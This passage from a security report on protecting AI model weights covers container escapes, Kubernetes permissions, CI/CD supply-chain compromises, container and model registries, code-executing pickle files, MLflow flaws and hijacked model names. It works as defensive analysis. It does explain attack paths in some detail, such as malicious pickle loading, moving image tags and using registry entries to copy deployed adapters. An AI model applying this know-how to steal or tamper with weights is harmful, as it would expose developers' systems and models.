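The toolkit has let containers escape more than once. Edera cites CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2024-0133, found by the security company Wiz, which allowed a crafted image to break out of its container. In 2025, NVIDIA fixed another escape, CVE-2025-23266, in version 1.17.8. Flaws like these change how much access the permissions in the table give. Normally, an attacker with an unprivileged pod on a weight node would need further steps to reach the weights. While the node runs a vulnerable toolkit, anyone allowed to start an ordinary GPU pod there can take control of the node, even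 if privileged pods are banned.

Networking add-ons set up each node's connections and often enforce the rules on outbound traffic, so an attacker who controls one may be able to remove the restrictions that would stop stolen weights from leaving. Monitoring agents need less access, since an agent that only collects measurements doesn't need the node proxy permission and rarely needs to change anything.

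Such an add-on exposes the weights in two ways. First, its supplier, or anyone who can alter its updates, has a program running on the weight node. Second, every copy of the add-on carries a token for the API server, and an attacker who escapes from a container on any node can steal that node's copy of the token. The Node authorizer and NodeRestriction don't limit what the attacker can do with it, because they restrict the kubelet, not the add-on. If the add-on is allowed to create pods or read Secrets throughout the cluster, the attacker can get from even the least important node to the weights in one step.

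The number of nodes then matters a great deal. Suppose a cluster has 500 nodes and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a successful container escape, independently of the others. This figure is again only an assumption for the arithmetic. If a powerful add-on runs on all 500, the chance that an attacker obtains its token is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

If the same add-on runs on only 20 nodes, the chance is about 2%. For this reason, Kubernetes recommends limiting the number of nodes that run powerful pods and keeping those pods away from publicly exposed ones. Where the add-on allows it, a better fix is to remove the powerful permissions, because a stolen token that can only report measurements is of little use no matter how many nodes the add-on runs on.

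Excessive permissions have been common even in products from large suppliers. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, investigated powerful permissions in widely used Kubernetes platforms and later reviewed the suppliers' responses. Most had made their infrastructure unprivileged by default, and one had done so through an optional add-on. Unit 42 credits Microsoft's AKS, Amazon's EKS, Google's GKE, Red Hat's OpenShift and the networking add-ons Antrea and Calico with tightening their access control, and acknowledges that removing permissions is often complex. These changes are encouraging because they show that the products didn't need all the permissions they had. They don't cover the other add-ons a developer installs, but Unit 42 offers a free tool, rbac-police, for checking the permissions in a cluster.

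Some excess permissions come from the customer's own shortcuts. Many add-ons run under the default service account in kube-system, the namespace for Kubernetes' own components. An operator can get them all working by giving that account full administrative rights. The Kubernetes documentation includes instructions for this, with a caution that the namespace then contains Secrets that grant control of the cluster. Separate accounts take more effort to maintain, but they prevent a flaw in one poorly written add-on from exposing everything.

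### When a cloud provider runs the control plane

On a managed service such as GKE, EKS or AKS, the cloud provider operates the API server and etcd, and only the provider can log in to those machines. A developer who serves weights from such a cluster must therefore trust the provider's staff and internal systems with the weights, even if the provider never touches a model file. Google Cloud nonetheless makes the model's owner responsible for protecting the weights, while Google looks after the underlying infrastructure.

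A managed control plane can still be a good choice. A large provider is likely to patch the API server faster than a small developer would, and using one removes the risk that someone leaves etcd open to the network. But the customer still controls most of the dangerous permissions, including who can create pods, which add-ons run on the weight nodes and what those add-ons' tokens can do.

Developers who want the benefits of orchestration without having to trust the orchestrator can use confidential computing. Google advertises that its GKE Hypercluster product provides cryptographic proof that even Google can't inspect a tenant's data. Kaiser is sceptical of how far such guarantees extend, arguing that confidential containers protect data in memory but leave the control plane, network, storage, identities and telemetry exposed, and that no tenant's attestation covers the shared API server,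 scheduler or etcd. Kaiser also describes BadAML, a 2025 attack in which the host inserts code into a confidential virtual machine as it starts. The code runs in the guest's kernel and alters its private memory, but attestation still succeeds.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems*, tested container systems designed to shield programs from a malicious host and orchestrator. They found twelve new bugs, some of which allowed code execution or leaked information. The bugs affect operating system interfaces, encrypted storage and networking, and orchestration, so they don't measure the danger from the control plane alone. But they mean that a developer who relies on such a system to keep the provider out has to trust a lot of new software instead.

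## Build and deployment pipelines

The control plane mostly carries out requests from other software, regardless of who runs it. In a cluster with frequent releases, most requests come from the deployment pipeline, which has its own machines and credentials. These are often outside the cluster and managed by a different team.

Each stage of the pipeline accepts what the previous stage produced and adds a power of its own, so authority accumulates along the way. An engineer can propose source code, the build machine can also publish images, the deployment tool can change what the cluster runs, and the tool that manages the cloud account can replace the nodes.

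| Tool | Inputs | Credentials it holds | Output | What an attacker there could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build runner | Source code, libraries, outside tools, caches, a base image | Upload rights to the container registry, often cloud keys | Container images | The content of every image it builds |
| Deployment controller that follows a repository | Configuration files | Read access to the repository, write access to the API server | New and changed cluster records | Any record its role covers, such as the model server's Deployment |
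| Infrastructure-as-code tool | Files that declare machines, networks and accounts | Wide rights over the cloud account | Changed cloud resources | Node images, network rules, identities |

### Build runners

A build runner is the machine that runs a build service's jobs. Most of the recent incidents involved GitHub Actions, the build service of the code-hosting site GitHub. Its jobs, called workflows, start automatically when someone changes the code. Many workflows have credentials for the developer's cloud accounts and for the registries where the developer publishes packages (Zorz, 2026, *Check your GitHub repos*).

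A runner executes more than the developer's own code. A typical job also runs install scripts from outside libraries, a compiler, a security scanner and ready-made steps that other people publish, which GitHub calls actions. These usually run on the same machine, so a minor tool can often access the same secrets as the step that uploads the finished image.

The GitHub action tj-actions/changed-files only lists the files that a change touches. In March 2025, attackers altered it and pointed many of its version tags to the malicious code. They got in with a credential from the project's bot account, according to BeyondMachines (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that over 23,000 repositories used the action, but BeyondMachines puts the confirmed leaks at dozens of repositories.

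The altered action wrote each job's secrets into the build log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. The logs exposed AWS keys, GitHub tokens and private encryption keys. The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack on 14 March because its monitoring software detected a runner contacting an unexpected address (Security Affairs, *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*, 2025). CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, told users to look for every use of the action between 12 and 15 March.

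The best-documented case of 2026 began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that looks for known flaws in images and that many teams run inside their build jobs. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, reports that attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in late February and took a privileged token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to move 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main action to malicious code. They also made the project's release automation publish a malicious version of the scanner. The team started removing the files about three hours later, but the attackers published two more malicious images on 22 March.

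The malicious code collected cloud credentials, registry passwords and Kubernetes tokens, then let the real scan run, so the jobs appeared to finish normally. security-advisories.pages.dev's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) counts over 10,000 workflow files that refer to the Trivy actions, which is a measure of possible exposure. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* points out that a scanner had no reason to flag the images, because the attackers had abused the publishing process rather than exploiting a software bug.

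The European Commission was one of the victims, and its case illustrates how far a credential from a runner can reach. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers obtained one of the Commission's AWS keys through Trivy on 19 March. The key carried management rights over other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into them. The attackers copied data belonging to websites of up to 71 clients, about 91.7 GB compressed and 340 GB unpacked. On 24 March, five days after the key was stolen, the Commission's security staff received their first alerts about unusual use of Amazon's interfaces and heavy network traffic.

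The 340 GB that the Commission lost was website data, including names and email addresses, and contained no model weights. But the files of some large models are no bigger than that, so a developer whose build jobs hold a key to the object store could lose its weights in the same way. CERT-EU advises checking whether pipelines have cloud keys at all and limiting any that remain to the minimum permissions.

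### Why source review misses a compromised build service

Reviewers approve source code, but the node runs what the build service made from it. The best-known description of this problem is *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. Ten years earlier, Paul Karger and Roger Schell's security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force had described an attack that exploits the same problem.

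Thompson's example was a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. Suppose an attacker adds a rule that makes the compiler insert a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will find the rule. So the attacker adds a second rule that makes the compiler insert both rules whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and deletes both rules from the source. All the source code is now clean, but the installed compiler still has the rules and inserts them into every new compiler built with it. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, can't protect people from tools they didn't make themselves.

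A compromised build service, like a compromised compiler, can add malicious code to software whose source is clean. While an attacker controls the service, it can add the code to every image it builds, so the attacker doesn't need the compromise to survive a rebuild of the service itself. That ability matters when the developer tries to clean up. Runners often start from an image that an earlier job on the same runners built, so rebuilding that image from clean source may reproduce the compromise. The developer has to start recovery from a machine the attacker never controlled.

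In May 2026 an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, closely resembled Thompson's scenario. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines levels of build security, the attacker proposed a code change, which triggered an automatic check of the package's size. The check ran the proposed code with the main repository's privileges, and the code altered a cache of downloaded files that later jobs reuse. When the release job loaded the cache, the attacker's code ran inside the job and took its publishing identity from memory.

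The attacker used this identity to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Each had a valid signed record naming the right repository, workflow and branch. The records were accurate because the release job had run there. Nobody had merged a malicious change, so reviewers had none to reject. According to Reinhardt in *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*, an outside researcher caught the attack within 20 minutes. SLSA notes that both release jobs ended in failure despite publishing packages, so an alert for that combination would have caught the attack within minutes.

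Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs call many companies' language models, twice in 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces two malicious releases in March to the Trivy scanner in the company's own pipeline. Users of the official container image were not affected, because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. The company then hardened its pipeline, but on 21 October that pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious release (LiteLLM, 2026), which also reached the container registries. Fixing versions protects a build against a supplier's bad release, but not against an attacker who controls the build itself.

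**Reproducible builds** are the most direct answer to the problem. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. A second party can then repeat the build on separate machines and compare digests, which won't match if a compromised runner has inserted anything. According to SLSA, an independent rebuilder in the TanStack case would not have shared the altered cache, so a clean rebuild would have exposed the difference. For a weight node, this works like a two-person rule, because an attacker has to compromise both builders and make them produce an identical malicious file.

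Making builds reproducible takes work, because builds can differ even without tampering, for example in their timestamps. Someone also has to compare the results before the release, because if a mismatch turns up a week later, the weights may already have been stolen.

A more basic limitation is that both builders use the same inputs. If they download the same malicious library, their results still match. A rebuild could have exposed the attack on TanStack's own packages, but a company whose model server included one of those packages would have built the same infected image twice. A malicious compiler that both builders use would also go undetected. David A. Wheeler's technique of diverse double-compiling checks for this by compiling the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler. The resulting compiler then compiles the same source again, and if the suspect is clean, the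 output is identical to the suspect's binary. Model servers also rely on GPU libraries that NVIDIA supplies as finished binaries, which developers can't rebuild.

### Deployment from a repository

In the older deployment method, the build runner holds a credential for the cluster and pushes changes to it. Argo CD and Flux, both open-source deployment tools, usually run inside a cluster and fetch the declared state from a repository. This is safer in one respect, because the runner no longer needs access to the cluster.

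Anyone who can write to the repository can change the cluster, up to the limit of the deployment controller's permissions. These permissions are usually broad, because a controller that deploys everything must be able to create every kind of record that appears in the repository. If the controller can create pods in the model server's namespace, anyone who can get one line into the configuration files has the same access to the weights as an engineer with the "edit" role there.

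After taking away the build runner's cluster credential, many teams save effort by letting the runner write each new image's digest into the configuration repository. The runner can then deploy whatever it builds, so removing the credential has achieved little. Requiring someone else to approve that edit restores the separation between building and deploying.

If an attacker changes the live cluster, the controller automatically restores the declared state. But if the attacker has changed the repository, the controller undoes the defenders' emergency fixes in the cluster until someone repairs the repository or pauses the controller. The people on call need permission to do one or the other, which a cluster login alone may not give them.

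The controller also stores credentials that can leak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55190* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in several versions of Argo CD from 2.13 to 3.1. A token for viewing a project, Argo CD's term for a group of applications, could also be used to retrieve the usernames and passwords for the project's repositories. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-55190* adds that an attacker needed a valid login or a stolen token and could tamper only with that token's projects. This was a software flaw, not a break-in, and it did not itself expose model weights.

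The flaw's severity for a particular cluster depended on what the leaked password could do. Read access let an attacker study the configuration, but an attacker with write access could change it, and the controller would then deploy the change. Argo CD only needs read access to the repository for its basic job, so a developer who had given it a read-only credential had already prevented the worse outcome.

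### Infrastructure as code

Tools such as Terraform apply the same idea to a whole cloud account. Engineers write files that declare the machines, networks and accounts they want. The tool compares these files with what exists and sends the cloud provider requests for the changes needed to match them. Its credentials must therefore allow it to create and delete almost anything the files can describe.

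Whoever controls the tool can reach the weights through the infrastructure beneath Kubernetes. They can replace the node image, the disk image that supplies each new node's operating system, kubelet and container runtime. Code in a malicious node image can read the memory of every ordinary pod on the machine, and no Kubernetes role restricts it. They can also loosen network rules so that copied weights can be sent out. Or they can change identities, for example by letting another account read the object store, which requires no code on a weight node.

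These tools usually let teams preview a change before applying it, and teams often run the preview automatically on every proposal. The preview may load plug-ins and read the real account with real credentials, so running it before approval can expose those credentials to whoever made the proposal. The tool's record of what it has built is also sensitive because it may include passwords. Aqua Security lists Terraform's records among the files that the Trivy malware looked for.

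An attacker can make the same kinds of changes without the tool, using credentials found on a runner. A campaign that began on 10 November 2026 did this. The security company Aikido, whose findings Zorz reports, counted 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts that opened test proposals in 61,764 repositories. The malicious code ran in over 1,800 of those repositories. Where it found cloud credentials, it could rewrite an AWS role so that any AWS account could use the role, and add new sign-in credentials to Azure applications. Replacing every stolen key does not remove either change, so the victim has to find and undo each one by hand.

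Infrastructure as code can help find an attacker's changes, because comparing the declared state with the actual state reveals an altered role. The comparison works only for resources that the files cover, so an identity the attacker created may never show up.

### Which pipelines can reach weight nodes

A large developer may have hundreds of pipelines, and most have nothing to do with the weights. The website pipeline, for example, publishes pages to web servers, so an attacker who took it over would have no path to a weight node. To classify a pipeline, the developer has to check where its output runs and what its credentials can access. The pipelines for the model server, the node add-ons and the node images are all inside the weight trust boundary. The pipeline for the company's standard base image is also inside it if the model server's image is built from that base. This pipeline is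 easy to overlook because a general tools team often runs it.

A shared runner can connect two pipelines that look separate. If one job leaves altered files or a running process behind, the next job on that machine inherits them. Jobs on different machines can also affect each other, as TanStack found when its size check, which had no permission to publish, compromised its release job through a cache they shared.

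A shared credential can give an attacker a path from one pipeline to another, even if their jobs never interact. If the website and the model server upload images through the same registry account, an attacker who takes over the website's pipeline may be able to replace the model server's image. In the November campaign, 10,431 of the test proposals went to repositories that the stolen account didn't own but could write to.

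Sharing runners between pipelines can greatly increase the risk of compromise. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 200 pipelines, five of which build software for weight nodes, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of compromise in a year. If the five are properly separate, an attacker has about a 2.5% chance of getting into at least one of them. If all 200 share runners that carry files from job to job, an attacker can reach the five through any pipeline, and the chance is about 63%.

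The Trivy attack provides some evidence that separation works. Aqua Security also sells a commercial product that includes the scanner. That product's pipeline shared no repositories, runners, secrets or signing systems with the open-source project, and it took in new Trivy code only after a delay and a review. Aqua found no indication that the attack had reached the commercial product. The company has an interest in that finding, though it brought in an outside firm, Sygnia, to help investigate.

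Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists attacks on build systems and outside libraries among six main routes to its weights. It describes a build pipeline that verifies signatures, and extra review for some changes to repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. This is a sensible start, but if orchestration systems must be trusted as much as the servers that hold weights, the extra review should extend to every repository whose pipeline deploys to those servers.

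None of the published accounts of the tj-actions, Trivy, TanStack, LiteLLM or November 2026 attacks reports the theft of model weights. The attackers were mostly after credentials, which they collected wherever they could. Two AI developers were among the victims when the TanStack attack spread to other companies' packages.

The attack reached Mistral, a French AI company, through one developer's device and led to malicious versions of its software packages. Mistral (2026) found no impact on its wider infrastructure. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the attackers offered 450 of its repositories for sale at about $25,000. The repositories contained about 5 GB of source code, including code for training and delivering models. That is far too little to hold a large model's weights, but the delivery code could help a later attacker work out the release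 path.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from source code repositories. OpenAI had to replace its app-signing certificates because those repositories contained them. It found no evidence that attackers had compromised its production systems or its intellectual property, which would normally include model weights.

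OpenAI had started to configure its package managers to refuse newly published versions, but the two devices didn't have the setting yet. The researcher caught TanStack's malicious packages in 20 minutes, LiteLLM's March releases were up for about 40 minutes, and Mistral's for about three hours. Waiting one day to install new versions would have avoided all of them, but would also have delayed urgent security fixes by a day. It would have done much less against the altered Trivy actions, because the attackers reused old version tags and gave the malicious code forged dates from years earlier. Aqua Security recommends referring to an action by the fingerprint of its exact code, which, unlike a tag, nobody can move to different code.

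## Container registries and model registries

Given a name, a container registry returns a program to run, and a model registry returns the address of the files to load. Someone who can change the result of either lookup can change what a weight node runs or loads without changing the source code, the build service or the cluster's records.

### Pulling an image by tag or by digest

When a node pulls an image by tag, it looks up the tag's current digest in the registry, then downloads the content with that digest. The node checks the download against the digest, but the registry supplied both, so the check catches only a damaged download. If the pod's record already contains a digest, the node skips the lookup. An attacker who controls the registry can then withhold the image but can't substitute another, because the node would reject an image whose digest doesn't match.

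How soon a moved tag takes effect depends on the pod's pull policy. For ordinary version tags, the default is IfNotPresent, under which a node reuses its stored copy of the image if it has one. According to Kubernetes, the default for an image with the tag "latest", or no tag at all, is Always, under which the node looks up the tag at every start. Kubernetes sets the default when someone creates the record and doesn't revise it later, so a Deployment that began with "latest" and then switched to a version number keeps looking up the tag at every start.

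Suppose a model server runs as 40 pods, each on its own node with a full copy of the weights, and someone moves the image's tag to a malicious image. Each pod has a 5% chance of restarting on any given day because of a crash or maintenance. A quarter of the restarts put the pod on a node that has never downloaded the image, and the rest leave it on the same node. These rates are invented. The table gives the expected number of pods that run the malicious image.

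| How the Deployment names the image | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days | Chance that at least one pod runs it within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, policy Always | 2 | 12 | 31 | 87% |
| Tag, policy IfNotPresent | 0.5 | 3 | 13 | 40% |
| Digest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A thief needs only one pod, so the last column matters most for theft. An attacker who also has the scheduler's credentials doesn't have to wait for a new pod to start, because those credentials allow deleting pods, and the Deployment's controller replaces each deleted pod.

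The IfNotPresent pull policy slows both the attack and the recovery. If the defenders point the tag back to the clean image, pods with the Always policy use it at their next start. Under IfNotPresent, a node that has stored the malicious image keeps using it until someone deletes the stored copy or replaces the node.

Teams that pack model files into images have to control who can read those images as well as who can change them. Otherwise, according to Kubernetes, pods may be able to use any image already on their node, including private images that their own credentials couldn't fetch. Another team's pod on a node that stores the model image could start that image and read the weights. The AlwaysPullImages admission controller prevents this by forcing a credential check every time a container starts. In version 1.35, the kubelet also began checking credentials for stored images by default,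 except those that operators load onto the node in advance. With AlwaysPullImages, if someone moves a tag to a different image, containers that use the tag get the new image at their next start, so the controller works best when pods specify images by digest.

### What write access to a container registry allows

Trend Micro's *Exposed Container Registries* explains that an attacker who can push to a registry can replace an image with a copy containing malicious code. If the model server runs that image, the table above shows the result. The attacker can also choose a target further from the weight nodes.

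An attacker can target a base image, the starting point to which a build adds the developer's own program. Pointing the base image's tag at a malicious image doesn't affect running pods, but the next build will start from the malicious image. The finished image gets a new digest that correctly identifies its infected content, and a Deployment that uses digests will then run it. To prevent this, the build file also has to name the base image by digest.

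Attackers can also target a pull-through cache, a registry that keeps copies of images from other registries. If a node requests an image that the cache doesn't have, the cache fetches it, saves a copy and passes it on. Large clusters use caches because hundreds of nodes may need the same image at once, and according to Kubernetes, some cloud providers cache public images automatically. An attacker who controls the cache can alter its copies without changing the original registry, so inspecting the original won't reveal the attack. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger for model files, where a poisoned local copy can keep running an attacker's code with no further network traffic. Digests are a strong defence here because a node that already has the right digest will reject an altered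 copy from any cache.

Nodes need permission to pull images but not to push them. Wiz disclosed in 2023 that two Alibaba Cloud database services had not separated these permissions. The Hacker News (2023) reports that the researchers escaped from a container to its node, gained access to the API server and obtained credentials for the company's private registry. Those credentials were meant for pulling, but they also allowed pushing. An attacker who compromised the first cluster could therefore have tampered with images in the registry and, through them, compromised every node that pulled them. There was no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

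### Where the digest comes from

A digest guarantees that a node runs one particular image, but whether that image is the right one depends on how the digest got into the pod's record.

Suppose an engineer replaces each tag in a configuration with the digest it currently points to in the registry. If an attacker has already moved a tag to a malicious image, the engineer copies that image's digest and pins every node to it. Some clusters automate this lookup. The Kubernetes documentation mentions third-party admission controllers that replace the tag in a new pod's record with a digest. This improves reliability by making all the pods in a workload run the same code. But if the tag has already moved, it also removes the mix of old and new pods that might have alerted someone to the change.

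The build service is a better source for an image's digest than the registry, because it can record the digest before the image reaches the registry. The registry then can't determine which code runs, though a compromised build service can still produce a malicious image with a correct digest. The configuration repository becomes the weak point, because anyone who can edit the digest there can select another image. Developers can add a signature that ties the digest to an approved build.

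The registry remains in the weight trust boundary for outages, since nodes can't start new pods without images. A developer can exclude it from the boundary for theft and tampering by changing a configuration file to specify images by digests from a trusted source, which is possible for few other components.

### Model files that run code

Many model registries, like the Kubeflow registry described earlier, store only metadata and pointers to the files. Someone who edits an entry can make the service load the wrong model. They can also do more in several ways, unless the files contain only numbers and the entry affects nothing else.

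| What the entry leads to | What can go wrong | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| A pickle-based model file | Instructions in the file run as it loads | A format that holds only data |
| Python code in the model's repository | The loader runs it | Keeping the model's code in the container image |
| A configuration file or adapter | It sends the loader to other files | Complete local copies, with outside downloads blocked |
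| The name of a container image | The node starts a different program | Choosing the image outside the model registry |
| A storage location | The server loads different files, or a job saves its results elsewhere | A digest from a separate source, and fixed storage permissions |

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. Some instructions import and call functions, which is necessary for rebuilding complicated objects. An attacker can use these instructions to write a model file that runs system commands with the model server's permissions while the model loads.

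Because the malicious file replaces the real one, the weights may not be in that process's memory. But the process usually has credentials for the object store, where the real files may still be. A thief could therefore copy the weights from there, unless the credentials cover only the files that the entry names.

Pickle has been declining but is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an earlier rise in monthly downloads of pickle repositories, from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. These figures probably overstate the use of pickle itself, because people often keep the pickle file after converting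 a model to a safer format. *PickleBall* (2025) attributes 1.70 billion monthly downloads to repositories with both versions, and many of those users may have loaded the safer one.

Other formats carry a similar risk. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several ways of saving a model that let an attacker add code to the file, including joblib, dill and HDF5. A rule that bans only files with "pickle" in their description would miss these, as well as files saved with PyTorch's ordinary save function, which uses pickle internally.

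Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and labels the suspicious ones. Scanning is difficult because harmless models use some of the same functions as malicious ones. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the scanner PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. None of the three established scanners they tested could process a set of files packaged to avoid scanning, although machine-learning software would still load such files. Their own scanner detected all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones, but attackers haven't had time to adapt to it.

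A restricted loader instead runs only approved functions, and it sometimes refuses harmless files. The PickleBall loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. That would be a nuisance for a site that accepts models from everyone, but a developer that serves its own model can avoid this by choosing the file format.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors is a file format that Hugging Face developed to replace pickle. A safetensors file has a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. It contains no instructions, so a program that reads it correctly has nothing to execute. A bug in the reading program could still let a malformed file cause harm, but a simple format is much easier to check. Hugging Face says the security firm Trail of Bits has audited safetensors.

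An attacker can alter the weights in a safetensors file to change the model's answers, or replace them with another model's weights, and the file will still be valid. The format also covers only the weights, and a model repository usually contains other files.

Some of those files are Python code. New model designs often need code that the standard libraries don't yet include, so developers publish it next to the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code, and the code then has the same rights as any other Python program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Of these models, 64.4% generate text, which is the kind of model this report concerns. The researchers also ran four of the security tools that Hugging Face uses, and none reported anything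 in the Python code that runs during loading.

A developer with its own model architecture also needs custom code. It can put that code in the container image, where reviewers see each change and the image's digest covers it, and leave `trust_remote_code` off. Someone who edits the model registry then can't use that setting to introduce new code.

Configuration files contain only settings, but *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) found that some of these settings name other files or repositories for the loader to fetch. By changing one, an attacker can redirect the loader from a clean repository to a malicious one. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model, have the same weakness because their configuration usually names the base model. A reviewer who checks only the adapter's few megabytes of weights would not notice that the configuration now names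 a different base model.

In some registries, an entry can determine which program runs as well as which model is used. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes an example in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models, where an exported model included a file that named the container image to run. The researchers changed the image, imported the altered model into the registry and deployed it in a test project. Their code could then read the project's other deployed models, including adapters for large language models, and the researchers copied them. Google has since fixed the flaws. The researchers took a customer's adapters, not Google's base model, but the attack still used a model registry entry to steal weights. A registry like this one therefore counts towards theft in the earlier example of eight components, and the baseline stays at 7.7% instead of falling to 6.8%.

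An attacker can also change the storage address in a registry entry. The model server then loads whatever is at the new address, and a training job that saves to an address from the registry may send new weights to the attacker's storage. Adding a digest to the entry doesn't help much, because someone who can edit the address can usually edit the digest too.

The digest needs to come from elsewhere, and Tinfoil (2026) provides an example. The company, which sells private AI services, computes one short hash that covers all of a model's files and puts it in a confidential virtual machine's startup settings. Attestation covers those settings, so a customer can check the hash from outside. When the model server reads the files, the operating system checks each 4-kilobyte block against the hash and returns an error if it doesn't match. In Tinfoil's tests, the hashes added about 0.8% to the size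 of the files, and a first load from a fast disk took about 80% longer. The checks don't slow the server after the weights have loaded. For public models, Tinfoil starts from a specific version on Hugging Face, so the hash proves that the server is using that version, but not that its publisher is honest.

### Flaws in MLflow

Researchers reported a series of serious flaws in MLflow during 2026. The flaws can be grouped by where an attacker's code would run or what data an attacker would reach, because taking over the registry's server is a different problem from taking over a model server.

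Several flaws affected the registry's own server. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes one, published in February, that let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. MLflow has issued an update. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1640* (2026) records another, rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity, in the function that creates models. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*, MLflow also left the addresses for submitting jobs open to anyone on the network, even when the operator had turned on password protection. This was dangerous only if the operator had enabled job execution.

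An attacker who controls the registry's server has access to every entry in the registry. The attacker may also be able to copy the weights directly if MLflow is set up to transfer model files itself instead of only pointing to them, because the server then has its own access to the file store. A team that uses this setting to avoid distributing storage credentials concentrates them on the vulnerable server.

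INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) describes an MLflow flaw in which a pointer alone could expose data. In versions up to 3.9.0, an outsider could register a model whose stored location was a path on the registry's own disk. MLflow would then return the file at that path to anyone who requested the model. An attacker could read files this way without running any code, and the files on such a disk can include passwords and keys.

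Other flaws let attackers run code on the machine that loads the model. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-2651*, a notice from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, rates one of these 9.0. Where MLflow transferred the files itself, it failed to check permissions on some uploads, so one user could overwrite another's model and run code on whatever machine loaded it. Version 3.10.0 fixed this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0596* (2026) describes another flaw, which applied when one optional serving component was switched on. MLflow inserted the model's address into a system command without checking it, so an attacker could run commands by crafting the address, even if the organisation had banned pickle and custom code.

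The most recent flaw may be the hardest to fix. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026), published on 8 September, reports that a crafted model can run code when MLflow loads it, and lists every version since 0.0.1 as affected. Because the flaw has existed since the first release, it suggests that MLflow was designed to assume people trust the models they load. Operators can't rely on an update to change that design, so they need to control who can write model files.

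These reports describe flaws but don't establish that anyone used them to steal weights. A large developer may also use its own registry that shares none of MLflow's code. But the flaws were in uploads, file paths, job submission and serving, and most of these functions have little to do with keeping a catalogue. A registry that only returned an address and a digest would have had far fewer places for such mistakes.

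### Reused model names

The owner of a public model name can change. On Hugging Face, a name consists of an author and a model, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. Unit 42 reported in 2025 that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the author's name again. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old name, and programs that request the model by name will download the new model.

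If the original author deleted the account without transferring the model, those programs fail until someone takes the name, so their owners may notice. Owners get less warning if the model was transferred to another organisation, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. If the first organisation later deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect. The programs then load the attacker's model without any interruption or change to their code.

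Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from authors whose accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered some of those names, uploaded models containing their own code and deployed them. On both platforms, the code ran on the machine that served the model, though on Vertex AI it was confined to a container with limited access. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found the weakness in thousands of open-source projects, and said it remained a problem for anyone who downloads models by name alone.

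A developer doesn't download its own large model from Hugging Face, but it may use small public models alongside it, for example to filter prompts. If one of these runs on a server that holds the large model's weights, its name matters as much as a container image tag.

Unit 42 recommends specifying an exact version of the model, which Hugging Face identifies by a hash of the repository's content. If someone else takes over the name, the new repository won't contain that version, so the download fails instead of delivering a malicious model. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 also recommends checking the model once and copying it to the organisation's own storage. This is the better choice for a weight node, which then doesn't need to contact Hugging Face. Teams also need to find the model names they use. Unit 42 found reusable names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where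 few people would look for a dependency.

### Hosted AI platforms

Wiz has most clearly demonstrated that registries can connect otherwise separate systems. Its researchers tested several companies that run customers' models on shared machines, starting as ordinary customers and trying to reach other customers' data.

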